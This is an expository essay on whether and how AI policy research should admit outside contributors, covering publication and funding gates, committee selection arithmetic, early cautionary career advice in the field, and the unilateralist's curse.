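# Openness and Gatekeeping in AI Policy Research

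## Who counts as an outsider in AI policy research?

AI policy research is the study of what governments, companies and other institutions should do about artificial intelligence, such as which laws to pass, which bodies to set up and what to require of AI developers. Most of it comes from universities, think tanks and AI companies. People who work at none of these also write it, and some of their work reaches governments. People already in the field disagree about whether to encourage these contributors.

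Someone with a master's degree in public policy, an ordinary job and no affiliation can write forty pages in favour of a particular way of regulating AI, and nobody can stop them from putting the text on a website. Whether it reaches more readers can depend on a journal editor, a foundation's grant officer, a fellowship's selection panel, a civil servant choosing what to read, or the moderators of a preprint server (a site where researchers post papers before, or without, review by other specialists). Any of these people could also help the author with money, criticism or an introduction. Whether they should depends on how often such authors are right, how much damage they do when they are wrong, and how well anyone can tell in advance which of them are right.

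### The field and the people in it

The field includes AI strategy research and AI policy research in the narrow sense. AI strategy research is about how humanity should handle the arrival of advanced AI, including its political, economic and military sides. A typical question is whether war would become more likely if one country pulled far ahead in AI, and whether an agreement reached beforehand could reduce that risk. The narrower kind of policy research is about concrete rules, institutions and government action. One such question is whether a regulator should approve the most capable AI models before release or only penalise their makers after something goes wrong. People who answer the regulatory question usually assume some answer to the strategic one, so "AI policy research" here covers both unless the distinction matters.

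Researchers have not settled on definitions of AI strategy, AI policy and AI governance. *Framing AI strategy* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) defines AI strategy as research that informs interventions "to make AI go better". Brundage (2024), who then managed a policy research team at OpenAI, defines AI policy as the theory and practice of "authoritative decision-making about AI" by public and private bodies, and treats "AI governance" as a synonym. Brundage divides the work into research, implementation and engagement with interested parties, and adds that many jobs mix them. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (Maas, 2023) reviews the competing vocabularies and finds that they overlap heavily. Maas recommends a broad field and quotes the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who argues that it should be "inclusive to heterogenous motivations and perspectives" because any of a dozen disciplines may hold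 the missing piece of a problem. Dafoe's point is about disciplines and motives and doesn't settle how to treat people without formal positions, but a field that expects help from unexpected directions has some reason to pay attention to them.

According to Brundage, company staff know most about the newest technology and government staff know most about which policies are feasible, but both find it hard to publish under their own names because readers may take a paper for the organisation's official position. Academics and people in civil society (think tanks, advocacy groups and other non-profits) have more freedom and look more impartial, but they have less money, less computing power and older information. People working alone have the same freedom as academics but even less money, computing power and up-to-date information.

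Existing counts give a rough idea of how AI research is divided between universities and companies. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers papers from January 2020 to March 2025 and splits the credit for each among its authors' institutions. It credits the universities in its sample with 3,140 papers on generative AI, 438 of them on safety and reliability, and the companies with 1,272, 255 of them on those topics. Policy and governance remained a low priority in the companies' research throughout the period. But these counts cover only research papers, and much policy work takes other forms. Velasco and Trager (2025), for example, published *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo on the international AI summits, with co-authors from eighteen institutions, including Oxford, Tsinghua, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, several small non-profits and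 Google DeepMind. The memo lists no author without an affiliation.

Most AI policy research appears in reports, memos, preprints, newsletters and forum posts. Brundage describes a range of formality from tweets to journal articles and advises newcomers not to spend all their time at the formal end, partly because timing matters so much. A paper published in February may be worth less than the same paper published in January. Some of the informality also has historical origins. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* recounts how researchers worried that AI might threaten humanity's survival built their own intellectual community outside academia, leaving behind some of academia's strengths along with its problems.

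### Outside the companies, or outside the field

People who write about AI use "outsider" in two senses. In the AI safety community, it often means anyone who does not work at a leading AI company, which includes an Oxford professor with a large grant and a seat on a government advisory panel. In the sense that matters for the policy graduate, an outsider is someone who works on AI policy without a post at, or close ties to, an established research group, think tank, AI company or government body. The professor is an insider by this definition because he or she has close ties to government.

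An independent researcher is an outsider who does sustained research while living on grants, savings or another job. For example, Mikhail Arbuzov, Lee Mosbacker and Sisong Bei give "Independent Researcher" as their affiliation on *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), which simulates how machine-learning conferences choose papers.

The line between insiders and outsiders is easy to define but harder to apply, because people can cross it, sometimes within a few months. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Machado and colleagues, 2026) came out of a summer cohort of the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact, an organisation that runs training programmes. Whatever the members' standing beforehand, the programme gave their work an institutional name, and the team could call on a dozen named people, and others besides, to check its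 findings country by country. Someone working alone could have written to the same people, but might have received fewer replies.

That example suggests that an affiliation is several things at once. *Let's have more partial insiders* (2026), a post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place, makes this argument about AI companies. An employee of an AI company has access to unreleased models, free computing power, private information about the company's plans, a hearing from its leaders, and a salary and shares that make criticism awkward. These usually come together, but the post calls the coupling "a choice made by specific people" and considers it open to negotiation. A company could show a model to somebody it does not pay, or share its plans with somebody who keeps the right to criticise them in public, though the post concedes that this would complicate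 security. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* also discusses private information separately from access to new models. It points out that employees lack much of the information too, because what they most want to know may be at a competitor.

The same reasoning applies to think tanks and research groups, where members get a salary, colleagues who read drafts, invitations to meetings, and a name that readers recognise. These benefits can be offered separately. A foundation can provide a salary without colleagues, and a group can read an outsider's draft without hiring the author. Asking whether to "let outsiders in" treats these choices as a single decision, even though some benefits are easy to share and others are expensive or risky.

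### Five gates

Gatekeeping means deciding whom to hire or whose work to publish, fund, share or take seriously. Careful editors do it as well as closed cliques, though the word is often used as a criticism. The policy graduate will encounter it in five places.

- Publication: editors and conference committees choose what to print, usually after peer review, the assessment of a paper by other specialists, which has a mixed record of telling good work from bad.
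- Funding: foundations and other grantmakers decide who can afford to do the work full time.
- Jobs and training: employers and fellowship panels decide who gets a salary, supervision and colleagues.
- Online platforms: moderators of forums and preprint servers decide what appears there, and who may post.
- Private discussion: authors decide who sees a draft, and organisers decide who comes to the meeting.

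Brundage says that no formal credential would guarantee that a candidate adds value, and calls written output a kind of "currency" in AI policy careers. This helps people without ties to a famous university, provided they can get their writing read. Brundage's impression in 2024 was that junior applicants far outnumbered junior jobs and that senior researchers able to supervise them were scarce. Fellowships take some of the applicants who cannot find jobs. The *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* at GovAI, an AI governance research group, is open to early-career people as well as experienced researchers and professionals in adjacent fields. Applicants still go through a selection process.

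Restrictions on one publishing venue also affect people more when they have no alternative. Since October 2025, the computer science section of arXiv, the largest preprint server in that field, has taken review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them through peer review, as *Attention Authors* (2025) announced. An essay in favour of a new AI regulation is very likely a position paper. The rule applies equally to a Stanford professor and the policy graduate, but the Stanford Digital Repository promptly reminded Stanford authors that they could post such papers there and receive a permanent identifier at once. In January 2026, Library Learning Space (2026) reports, arXiv also stopped accepting a university email address as sufficient for first-time authors and began to require an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field. This change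 takes a privilege away from newcomers at universities, but it still favours people who work alongside an established author.

Exclusion from private discussion is harder to observe, since it leaves no rejection letters. An older LessWrong post, *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs?*, asks why people comment so willingly on drafts in shared documents, whether they would do the same in public, and how to keep the arguments from "going to waste". The obvious defence of the practice is that people speak more candidly among a few colleagues than in public. But an outsider may spend months on an idea that a private group has already examined and dropped.

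### Two ways for a gate to fail

Gatekeepers can err by accepting work that is wrong or harmful (false acceptance) or by rejecting work that is right and useful (false rejection).

| | The gate lets it through | The gate keeps it out |
|---|---|---|
| The work is right and useful | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
| The work is wrong or harmful | False acceptance | Correct rejection |

Gatekeepers hear far more about the bad reports they accept than about the good ones they reject, because someone eventually acts on a bad report or refutes it, while the rejected good ones mostly disappear.

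*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) shows how the two errors depend on the rule for acceptance. In its model, each member of a committee judges a project separately and imperfectly, and the committee accepts the project if enough members approve. Suppose three referees read policy reports, and each approves a good report 80% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time. If p is one referee's chance of approving, the chance that at least two of the three approve is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or about 90% for a good report and 22% for a bad one. Changing the number of approvals required gives the following results:

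| Approvals needed, out of three | Good reports kept out | Bad reports let through |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 66% |
| Two | 10% | 22% |
| Three | 49% | 3% |

Each step down the table reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, because the committee becomes stricter without learning anything more about the reports. Better referees reduce both errors. If each referee approves 90% of good reports and 20% of bad ones, a committee that requires two approvals out of three rejects 3% of good reports and accepts 10% of bad ones. Adding referees of the original quality also helps. With five referees and three approvals needed, the errors are 6% and 16%, but the committee has to do two thirds more reading. Sah and Stiglitz observe that if evaluation cost nothing, perfect selection would be easy. Their arithmetic assumes that referees err independently, so five referees who trained together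 and share a blind spot would improve selection less than five independent ones.

The top row of the table applies to more of AI policy than it may seem. An author rejected by one outlet can try another, and needs only one acceptance. If each of ten outlets independently accepted only 5% of bad reports, an author who submitted a bad report to all ten would still have about a 40% chance of getting it published. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) compared this arrangement, which they call a polyarchy, with a hierarchy, in which every level must agree. They judged the conditions that favor a polyarchy "more plausible". However, they were considering economic projects, where the losses from a bad factory usually fall on its investors, and a bad law affects everybody.

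A better judge accepts fewer papers that belong below the cutoff and rejects fewer that belong above it. In the model of *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026), an editor who could see true quality would accept every paper above a line and reject every paper below it. When the editor's view is noisy, the fate of papers near the line depends partly on luck, and more noise widens the band of papers affected. Moving the line changes which papers fall in that band but not how wide it is.

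There is some evidence, though from machine learning rather than policy, on what happens when a gatekeeper restricts authors without changing how papers are judged. Arbuzov and colleagues calibrated a simulation to two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had committees review the same papers twice. When they simulated the present system of about three full reviews per paper, papers ranking between the top 3% and the top 10% got in only 74% of the time, while about one accepted paper in ten came from the bottom half. They then added a limit on submissions by authors who have never published at a major venue, modelled on a rule that another conference, ICLR, has adopted for 2027. The limit did not improve selection, as 89% of the top 3% of papers got in, compared with 91% without it. The most recent entrants made up 29% of the authors but led 76% of the blocked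 papers, although the model gave them the same spread of ability as everyone else. The results depend heavily on that assumption, which a defender of gatekeeping in AI policy would dispute.

Changing the method of judging did better. A design in which many readers rank short summaries, and only the finalists receive full reviews, accepted 95.5% of the papers in the 3–10% band using a little over half the expert hours. For this result, Arbuzov and colleagues had to assume how accurately people judge summaries. They also treat whatever readers' judgments have in common as quality, so a prejudice shared by all the readers would count as quality too. This limitation matters to outsiders because many of them suspect that reviewers share such a prejudice.

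For a given set of judges, how strict a gate should be depends on the harm and benefit of the projects submitted. Sah and Stiglitz express this as a ratio: the total harm the bad projects would do if all of them were approved, divided by the total benefit of the good ones. With the three original referees, one approval should be enough when the ratio is below about 0.2, two when it is between about 0.2 and 2, and all three when it is above about 2. In AI policy, both the harm and the benefit are guesses, so people who agree entirely about how good the referees are may still want different gates. Someone who thinks most amateur proposals are harmless and a few are valuable will want an easy gate, while someone who thinks one bad proposal could set off an arms race will want a strict one.

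## Why were newcomers advised to hold back?

In the late 2010s, the people working on AI strategy mostly feared false acceptance. There were few of them, and many belonged to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. They worried that governments would find a badly chosen AI policy hard to undo. Carrick Flynn set out the resulting advice to newcomers in detail in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017). Flynn had been the main recruiter at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford, for over a year, and managed its AI strategy programme. The piece gave Flynn's personal view, though twelve people, including Brundage and Dafoe, had commented on drafts.

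### Flynn's argument

Flynn thought the main questions of AI strategy were "entangled" and poorly defined, so researchers could hardly tell where to start. Ben Garfinkel, one of the twelve commenters, gave the example of asking how AI might plausibly develop and how the right policies would differ between scenarios. AI might improve steadily, as technology did during the industrial revolution, or it might leap from roughly its present level to far beyond human ability. A policy that helps in the first case could be useless in the second. But researchers had no agreed list of scenarios, and terms such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what human minds can) were too vague to use in making one.

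Flynn used the term "disentanglement research" for sorting such questions into pieces that other people could study. Economists, lawyers and others could then work on those pieces, and policy recommendations would follow. Few people seemed able to do this sorting. Flynn cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom as a model and admitted to having tried and failed. The only good sign that a person had the talent was having done it before, although anyone could recognise good work once it was finished.

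Most concrete policy therefore had to wait. Flynn thought nobody knew whether there should be a national AI laboratory, or whether companies should pay for every AI accident even when they had taken care. Guessing was dangerous, in Flynn's view, because early choices tend to stick. Campaigners who have just persuaded a legislature to pass a law will struggle to get it to pass the opposite one, and it is "much easier to start an arms race than to stop it". Flynn considered only three recommendations to governments safe: fund safety research, commit to using AI for the common good, and avoid arms races. A tentative fourth was to set up joint international research projects in neutral countries. Brundage replied in an endnote that such projects might leak information and make the subject more political.

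The last step in the argument was that organisations lacked the managers and administrators they needed to build research teams. FHI alone had to fill four operations posts within a few months, and other groups had similar shortages. Flynn concluded that "a large majority" of the people who wanted to help, including extremely talented ones, would find it hard to contribute directly in the near future.

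Flynn wanted these people to stay and told them "you are wanted in this space". Flynn advised them to study, take operations jobs or seek influential positions, especially in the US federal government, and to keep in touch so that they could act quickly once the right direction was clear. Flynn suggested that readers who were unsure of their talent for disentanglement pick a difficult question, "take a run at it", and send in the result if it went well. Flynn discouraged early policy proposals and warned people not to expect a job, but welcomed independent attempts at research, such as work on how AI might develop.

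The post is now labeled "(No longer endorsed)". Flynn gives no reason there, and a reader who asked for an update after three years got no answer in the thread. Flynn may have withdrawn the diagnosis, the career advice or both. Other people in the field went on giving similar advice for years. Flynn became the founding assistant director of the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford and later a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, according to Brookings' *Carrick Flynn*.

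### The costs of waiting

Readers objected at once. A commenter called klevanoff agreed with most of the post but thought delay could do at least as much harm as a mediocre recommendation. If careful people stay silent, less careful people will make the proposals and gain the reputation and contacts that determine whom officials listen to next time. China had published a national AI strategy a few months earlier, and think tanks in Washington were hiring. klevanoff expected inaction by strategists to lead to "less considered policy" rather than no policy. Early proposals also help because critics can start improving an idea once it is public, and reversible mistakes do less harm when people make them early.

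This objection rests on the same premise, that early choices stick, but leads to the opposite conclusion. If the first proposals to reach a government have lasting influence, it matters a great deal who writes them. Holding back careful newcomers is therefore harmful, and the harm is small only while nobody else is writing proposals.

Another reader doubted that clever generalists were the right people to work on AI strategy, which depends on how governments, companies and academic communities behave. People learn this mostly from experience. The reader, who had worked in medicine, predicted that ten smart effective altruists theorising about the medical establishment would produce nonsense that an experienced professional could refute in minutes. Flynn partly agreed, since the post also asked for people with experience of diplomacy, defence, law and Chinese politics. On this view, a civil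 servant or hospital manager from outside the field might contribute more than a promising philosophy student already in it.

A third reader asked whether the bottleneck would ever clear, and suggested trying policies and learning from the results. Four years later, Luke Muehlhauser led AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, a large funder. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), he reported that after hundreds of hours of discussion with other veterans, he had found "very little consensus" on which goals were worth pursuing, or even on whether faster AI progress would raise or lower the risk. He added that there might be less agreement than a few years before.

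Muehlhauser still hoped for breakthroughs but advised patience, suggesting that one good option was to build credibility "over many years of dedicated service". Most people who wanted to do strategy research should first study widely, talk at length with veterans, and work in a key government or a top AI laboratory, ideally both. Otherwise, they could take a narrow question from someone with that background. Muehlhauser also guessed that if a period of decisive choices about AI came this century, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. If it began in 2025, someone who took the advice in 2021 would have had four years to become credible. Waiting is a good plan when research is steadily reducing the uncertainty, but by Muehlhauser's account, research had not reduced it much.

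### Fragile fields

*Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives another reason for caution, which is that one person's failure can set back everyone else working on the same problem. A bad project in a "fragile field" can change what donors, officials and future recruits think of the whole subject. Fields are fragile when they have no settled reputation or direction, when it is hard to tell whether a project is working, when experts disagree, when opponents are ready to exploit mistakes, or when some information is dangerous to spread. Global health is fairly safe by these tests, but AI policy and strategy "might be the very riskiest" area that the organisation recommends.

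80,000 Hours uses its own history to illustrate the danger of early choices. When it was new, it promoted "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. It was not confident that this was the best advice, but the idea brought easy publicity. It has since said several times that most people should not do this, but many still believe it is the organisation's main recommendation. Other damage is harder to notice. Someone who announces a project and then neglects it may deter a better-qualified person from starting the same one. Mediocre papers can put off good students, because any paper in a young field may be the first a student reads.

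The argument was circulating by 2018, when two speakers at an effective altruism conference in London said that newcomers could do harm much more easily in AI policy than in global development. They did not want to stop people from starting projects, but they advised them to learn the field, choose work that suited their skills, send a one-page summary to people who could criticise it, and take the criticism seriously. They also told the audience, half in jest, that attending the conference was a good sign. People outside the movement did not attend, and they had fewer critics to send a summary to.

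80,000 Hours similarly advises people to drop any option with a very large downside, build expertise, consult widely, match the project to their abilities, and avoid steps that are hard to reverse. It suggests that anyone unsure whether to publish consider showing the work privately to a specific group, and says that approval from a respected journal or other experts is probably enough to justify publishing. *Long term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, career advice from the same organisation that appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2021, more directly recommends spending the first few years on learning, research and meeting people "rather than pushing for a specific proposal". One reason it gives is the unilateralist's curse, in which a harmful act becomes more likely as more people are able to take it alone.

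Two of the examples in 80,000 Hours' article give limited support to restraint by newcomers. The worst reputational disaster it describes is the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, was among the best-known supporters of effective altruism. Advice to unknown people about their first papers would not have prevented it. The other example is Ignaz Semmelweis, who realised in 1847 that doctors could save patients by washing their hands, but quarrelled with colleagues and failed to persuade them. Thousands of patients then died. The article uses his case to show the importance of clear communication and good relationships. But Semmelweis was right and the hospital system made the fatal mistake, so his case also shows the danger of rejecting a correct idea.

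80,000 Hours itself expects that cautious people, who need the warning least, will be the most likely to heed it. If so, the warning removes careful authors from the field and leaves overconfident ones, which could lower the average quality of what newcomers publish.

### Strategy in private documents

People who follow the advice to share drafts privately need someone to share them with. The early 2019 LessWrong post *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs?* reports that private drafts on AI safety often attracted ten times as many comments as a typical post on the Alignment Forum, a public site for AI safety research. Some of the commenters almost never wrote in public, and many of their arguments never became public because writers left them out of the final drafts.

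Respondents gave several reasons for preferring private documents. Staff of an organisation have to protect its reputation, and some ideas may be dangerous to spread. In private, people can be wrong without leaving a permanent record, and they don't have to spend time defending a careless remark to strangers. Authors can also pick the critics most likely to help. One respondent thought the field as a whole benefits when a small group refines rough ideas and the author publishes once the obvious mistakes are gone.

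The same respondent recognized that people who could contribute might never get into such a group, and suggested that members look for good public comments by outsiders and invite the people who wrote them. Another participant replied that people generally don't do this. Even those with some access found the system haphazard. One had "gotten in" to a couple of important unpublished drafts only by hearing of them by accident and asking. This participant was nervous about commenting because a poor remark might end the invitations.

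Later in 2019 a forum participant outside these circles heard that staff at FHI, OpenAI and similar places were doing a fair amount of strategy work in private. This person favoured a separate public discussion, because groups organised differently have different blind spots. An opponent answered that public strategy work was probably harmful on balance, since it would reveal dangerous ideas if done well and cause confusion if done badly. Because Bostrom and others had already published major works of AI strategy, the opponent had to argue that those had not come out of public discussion.

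One outsider saw a small sample of the private documents. They all seemed to assume that developers could make advanced AI both safe and competitive at a reasonable cost, so the main task was to stop companies and countries from skimping on safety as they raced each other. Meanwhile, technical researchers were discussing the possibility that no feasible amount of safety work would be enough, in which case governments would have to limit or halt AI development together. The outsider worried that the policy people were planning for the wrong problem.

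This is one person's impression of a few documents, though a reader with some knowledge of both groups confirmed it. Another reader put the chance of extreme international cooperation at only about 5%, and was content for many governance researchers to keep working on likelier measures that would also earn them credibility. So the private groups may have had a reason for their assumption, but outsiders could not examine that reason or point out the assumption to people who had never noticed making it.

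### Respectability

Much of the advice also rested on a belief that politicians and the public would misunderstand talk of human extinction or dismiss the people who raised it. Soon after FTX collapsed, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety group, disputed this on LessWrong. Since about 2017, the researcher had explained the risk to Uber drivers, academics and strangers at social events, and found that they followed it easily. The core of the argument is short: things smarter than people can outsmart them and cause trouble. The researcher suspected that the community had planned more drastic measures than it needed to because it did not count on sensible help from outsiders.

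Another participant answered that it is also easy to convince many people that aliens visit Earth or that lottery tickets are worth buying, so quick agreement proves little. People who accept that AI is dangerous may still choose a remedy that makes things worse. The participant gave the example of OpenAI, whose founders, on this account, first hoped to make advanced AI safer by giving it to everybody. The example is fair, since most AI safety researchers consider that remedy dangerous. But the founders were wealthy, well-connected technologists, so discouraging unaffiliated authors would not have stopped them.

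Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, went further and accused policy groups of hiding their views. Gabriel Alfour devised the Direct Institutional Plan for ControlAI, which campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* describes a process that "anyone can follow", which is to design policies against superintelligence, explain them to lawmakers, officials and journalists, and ask each to take a position. Before the campaign began, experts had warned that binding regulation and extinction were outside the Overton window, the range of ideas politicians can discuss without looking extreme. Alfour reports that in little more than a year the group briefed over 150 lawmakers in the United Kingdom, 112 of whom supported the campaign.

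Alfour believes that concern for respectability had consistently steered money and talent towards work that avoided plain talk about extinction, so the public and politicians heard about the danger ten years too late. The "spectre" of the title is this habit of finding clever reasons to do something other than talk plainly about extinction.

A critic who replied to Alfour counted only 35 of the House of Commons' 650 members among the 112 politicians. The rest sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish assemblies. The critic looked up five of the 35 and found that only one had spoken publicly about superintelligence. A motion about the dangers of AI chatbots had attracted 33 signatures in the Commons, so a few dozen names on a critical statement about AI may not mean much. Alfour replied that the campaign had shown that the experts' warnings were wrong, and pointed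 to two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026.

The signatures refute the claim that politicians will not listen to such talk. They are weak evidence that frankness produces laws, since politicians risk little by signing and binding regulation would cost companies a lot. The fragile-field argument also still partly holds, because 80,000 Hours was worried about naive or careless advocates, and ControlAI is a professional organisation with funding and staff. A newcomer sending badly argued emails to the same lawmakers might get a different reception.

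### After governments began to legislate

Governments did not wait for strategists to agree before making AI policy. China's rules for generative AI services took effect in August 2023, and the European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. In the United States, President Biden issued a broad executive order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. As klevanoff predicted, officials have acted with or without the advice of cautious researchers. An outsider who keeps quiet today leaves policy proposals to the companies, lobbyists and other researchers already making them.

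These cases are mixed evidence that early policies are hard to reverse. The American order lasted less than fifteen months, but a president can revoke an order alone, while changing the AI Act requires the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments. Flynn's worry therefore applies better to statutes than to orders. It applies only weakly to a report by an unknown author, because officials can ignore the report and many people would have to approve its proposals before they became law.

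80,000 Hours says that a single action is most likely to fix a field's direction while the field is small, and that this is not a very big concern in larger, established fields. People now work on AI policy in universities, companies, think tanks and ministries in many countries, so one weak paper can do less damage to the field's reputation than it could in 2017. The field is still fragile in other ways, because experts disagree, success is hard to measure and the parties have conflicting interests. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quotes the policy writer Anton Leicht, who accuses some advocates of recklessly raising AI's political profile and awakening "a dynamic they can no longer control". Alexander McCoy replied that a dislike of politics itself has too much influence in AI circles. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that the technical community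 that warned the public should first have built a broad coalition that could turn fear and anger into political action.

The belief that research is the main bottleneck has also weakened. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* points to measures that people already understand but do not use. SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices, gave its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that adopted every good practice in the industry would have scored 59%. Someone who can draft a clear law or explain it to a legislator may therefore be useful without any talent for disentanglement. But this argument applies only to measures whose value is already clear, not to the larger questions on which Muehlhauser's veterans disagreed.

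Flynn's observation about talent may still be true, but it does not support holding people back. If nobody can tell beforehand who will be good at this research, and anyone can recognise good work once it is done, it makes sense to let many people try and then judge the results. One of Flynn's readers proposed this in 2017, suggesting an open question with graded answers of a page or two. The reader guessed that a grader could spot most weak answers within a paragraph or two. Experienced people would still have to read the answers, though, and Brundage found that such people were scarce.

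## Does wider participation make harmful mistakes more likely?

The more people who can take a risky step alone, the more likely it is that one of them will misjudge it and go ahead. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem the unilateralist's curse and showed that it arises even when everybody means well. For example, in 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia, saying they could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

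*The Progressive* is a more awkward case for Bostrom and his co-authors. Staff at the American magazine worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions and published the mechanism in 1979. Probably only four governments knew it, and each had kept it secret. The staff thought secrecy left nuclear policy to a small elite, and that breaking it was worth the risk of helping more countries build the bomb. Bostrom and his co-authors say it may be too soon to judge whether the staff were right.

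### The arithmetic

In the model, several people can each carry out the same act, and its value to the world does not depend on who does it. All of them want what is best for everyone. Nobody knows the true value, so each person estimates it, with an independent random error that is as likely to be positive as negative. Each person acts if their own estimate is above zero.

Suppose an act's true value is −1, so the world is better off without it, and people's errors in estimating that value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person has a probability p of about 16% of wrongly judging the act to be good. The chance that at least one of N people does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is 58% for five people and 82% for ten. If the five voted instead, a majority would approve the act only 3% of the time.

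Nobody in this example is reckless or biased, but the most optimistic person decides for everyone, much as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. People are less likely to go ahead with more harmful acts, but the risk still grows with the size of the group. If an act's true value is −3, the chance that at least one person goes ahead is under 1% among five people and 74% among a thousand.

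When an act is good, the same freedom makes it almost certain that someone will do it. If the act is worth +1, the chance that all five people wrongly hold back is about one in ten thousand. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls this the flipside of the curse and argues that if one country finds a way to keep advanced AI under control and shares it, others are likely to adopt it.

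Now suppose the act worth +1 needs the agreement of all five people. Each has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, so the chance that at least one of them blocks it is again 58%. Giving everyone a veto therefore creates a similar curse, because the most pessimistic person decides.

| Rule for five people | An act worth −1 goes ahead | An act worth +1 does not |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may act | 58% | 0.01% |
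| A majority decides | 3% | 3% |
| All must agree | 0.01% | 58% |

Bostrom and colleagues treat one member's power to block a group's action as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, and give the vetoes of the United Nations Security Council as an example. A panel on which any member can stop a publication has the same defect. The curse therefore supports making decisions as a group, but not giving every member a veto.

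### What one more person adds

In the model, each newcomer adds less risk when more people are already able to act. When a second person becomes able to carry out the act worth −1, the risk rises from 16% to 29%. An eleventh person raises it only from 82% to 85%. Keeping newcomers out can therefore prevent a lot of harm in a tiny field, but very little in a large one whose existing members are all free to act.

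Newcomers may judge less well than existing participants. Someone whose errors have a standard deviation of 2 would approve the harmful act 31% of the time, about twice as often as the others. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about campaigning on behalf of AI systems that might have morally important mental states, adds that people who misjudge an initiative more often will probably carry it out worse too. In its main example, ten organisations, each 90% reliable, decide whether to turn the subject into a national political issue before the science is ready. All ten will correctly hold back only about 35% of the time. If criticism from colleagues and from the other organisations cut each one's error rate from 10% to 3%, that figure would rise to about 74%. Better judgement can therefore substitute for exclusion, provided people can get this criticism.

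### The principle of conformity

As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" and suggest three ways to follow it. Under this principle, people who could act alone for the common good, or alone prevent others from acting, should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias.

People can share their evidence and reasons before deciding, which may resolve their disagreement. But this takes time, they may not know who else faces the same decision, and they can still disagree after hearing everything. Sharing the information is also sometimes dangerous in itself.

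They can also correct their own estimates. A person's choice matters only if nobody else acts, which presumably means everyone else has judged the act to be bad. The authors calculate that each of two people should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. This assumes that good and bad acts are equally common and that their values follow the same bell curve as the errors in people's estimates. For four people, the higher threshold cuts the chance that someone takes an act worth −1 from 50% to 9%. But it also makes them miss an act worth +1 about 6% of the time, which would almost never happen otherwise.

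*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, takes this reasoning further. If everybody stays silent because nobody else has spoken, the silence is no longer evidence of what the others think, and each person again has a reason to speak. The solution is for people who favour publishing to do so only some of the time. With fifteen people whose impressions are right 75% of the time, each of those in favour should publish with a probability of about 15%. A harmful paper then appears about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone acts on their first impression, but a useful paper goes unpublished 18% of the time. A majority vote would err in less than 2% of cases, so even rational people do much better by talking to each other.

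The third way is to defer in action while keeping one's own opinion. Even a rule that only the tallest person may decide would remove the group's bias, because that person is, on average, no more optimistic than anyone else. The authors prefer to rely on existing laws and customs, a vote, or, when nobody can organise one, a guess at how a vote would go. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They resumed after a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 agreed on safety guidelines.

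People do not make enough of these corrections unprompted. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants. Elected policymakers and AI researchers answered questions about imagined cases, while members of the public played games for money. In one game, described in Baldava's *Unilateralist*, a reward lay in one of two boxes. Each member of a group had a private hint and knew how reliable it was, and the group opened box A unless at least one member chose box B. Across the experiments, people usually acted alone too often. But they disliked being solely to blame for a bad result, which made them more careful when few people could act and they knew that the stakes were high. Those conditions fit an expert holding a dangerous secret better than an unknown author with a website.

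### Shared errors and different aims

Members of a close community read the same things and talk to each other, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. If all five people in the example made the same error, the harmful act would go ahead 16% of the time, whether any one of them could act alone or a majority had to agree. If half the variance in each person's error came from a shared source, the act would go ahead 41% of the time when any one of them could act alone and 11% of the time under a majority vote. Shared errors make the curse milder, but they also make voting much less effective against it.

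In three large experiments on foreign policy decisions, *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022) found that groups were as prone as individuals to several biases that can push countries towards conflict. This is one reason to value people who think differently.

The model also fails when people want different things. A company that lobbies for a rule to hurt its competitors may have correctly judged the effect on everyone else and not care, so pooling estimates would not change its mind. Vetoes also become harder to manage as the number of members grows. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) models a group in which each member can secure a private gain by blocking a measure or hope for a larger benefit if everyone lets it pass. Suppose the benefit is ten times the private gain. With two members, each should let the measure pass if the other has at least a 10% chance of doing so.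 With five members, each of the others must have at least a 56% chance, and with 29 members that minimum rises to 92%.

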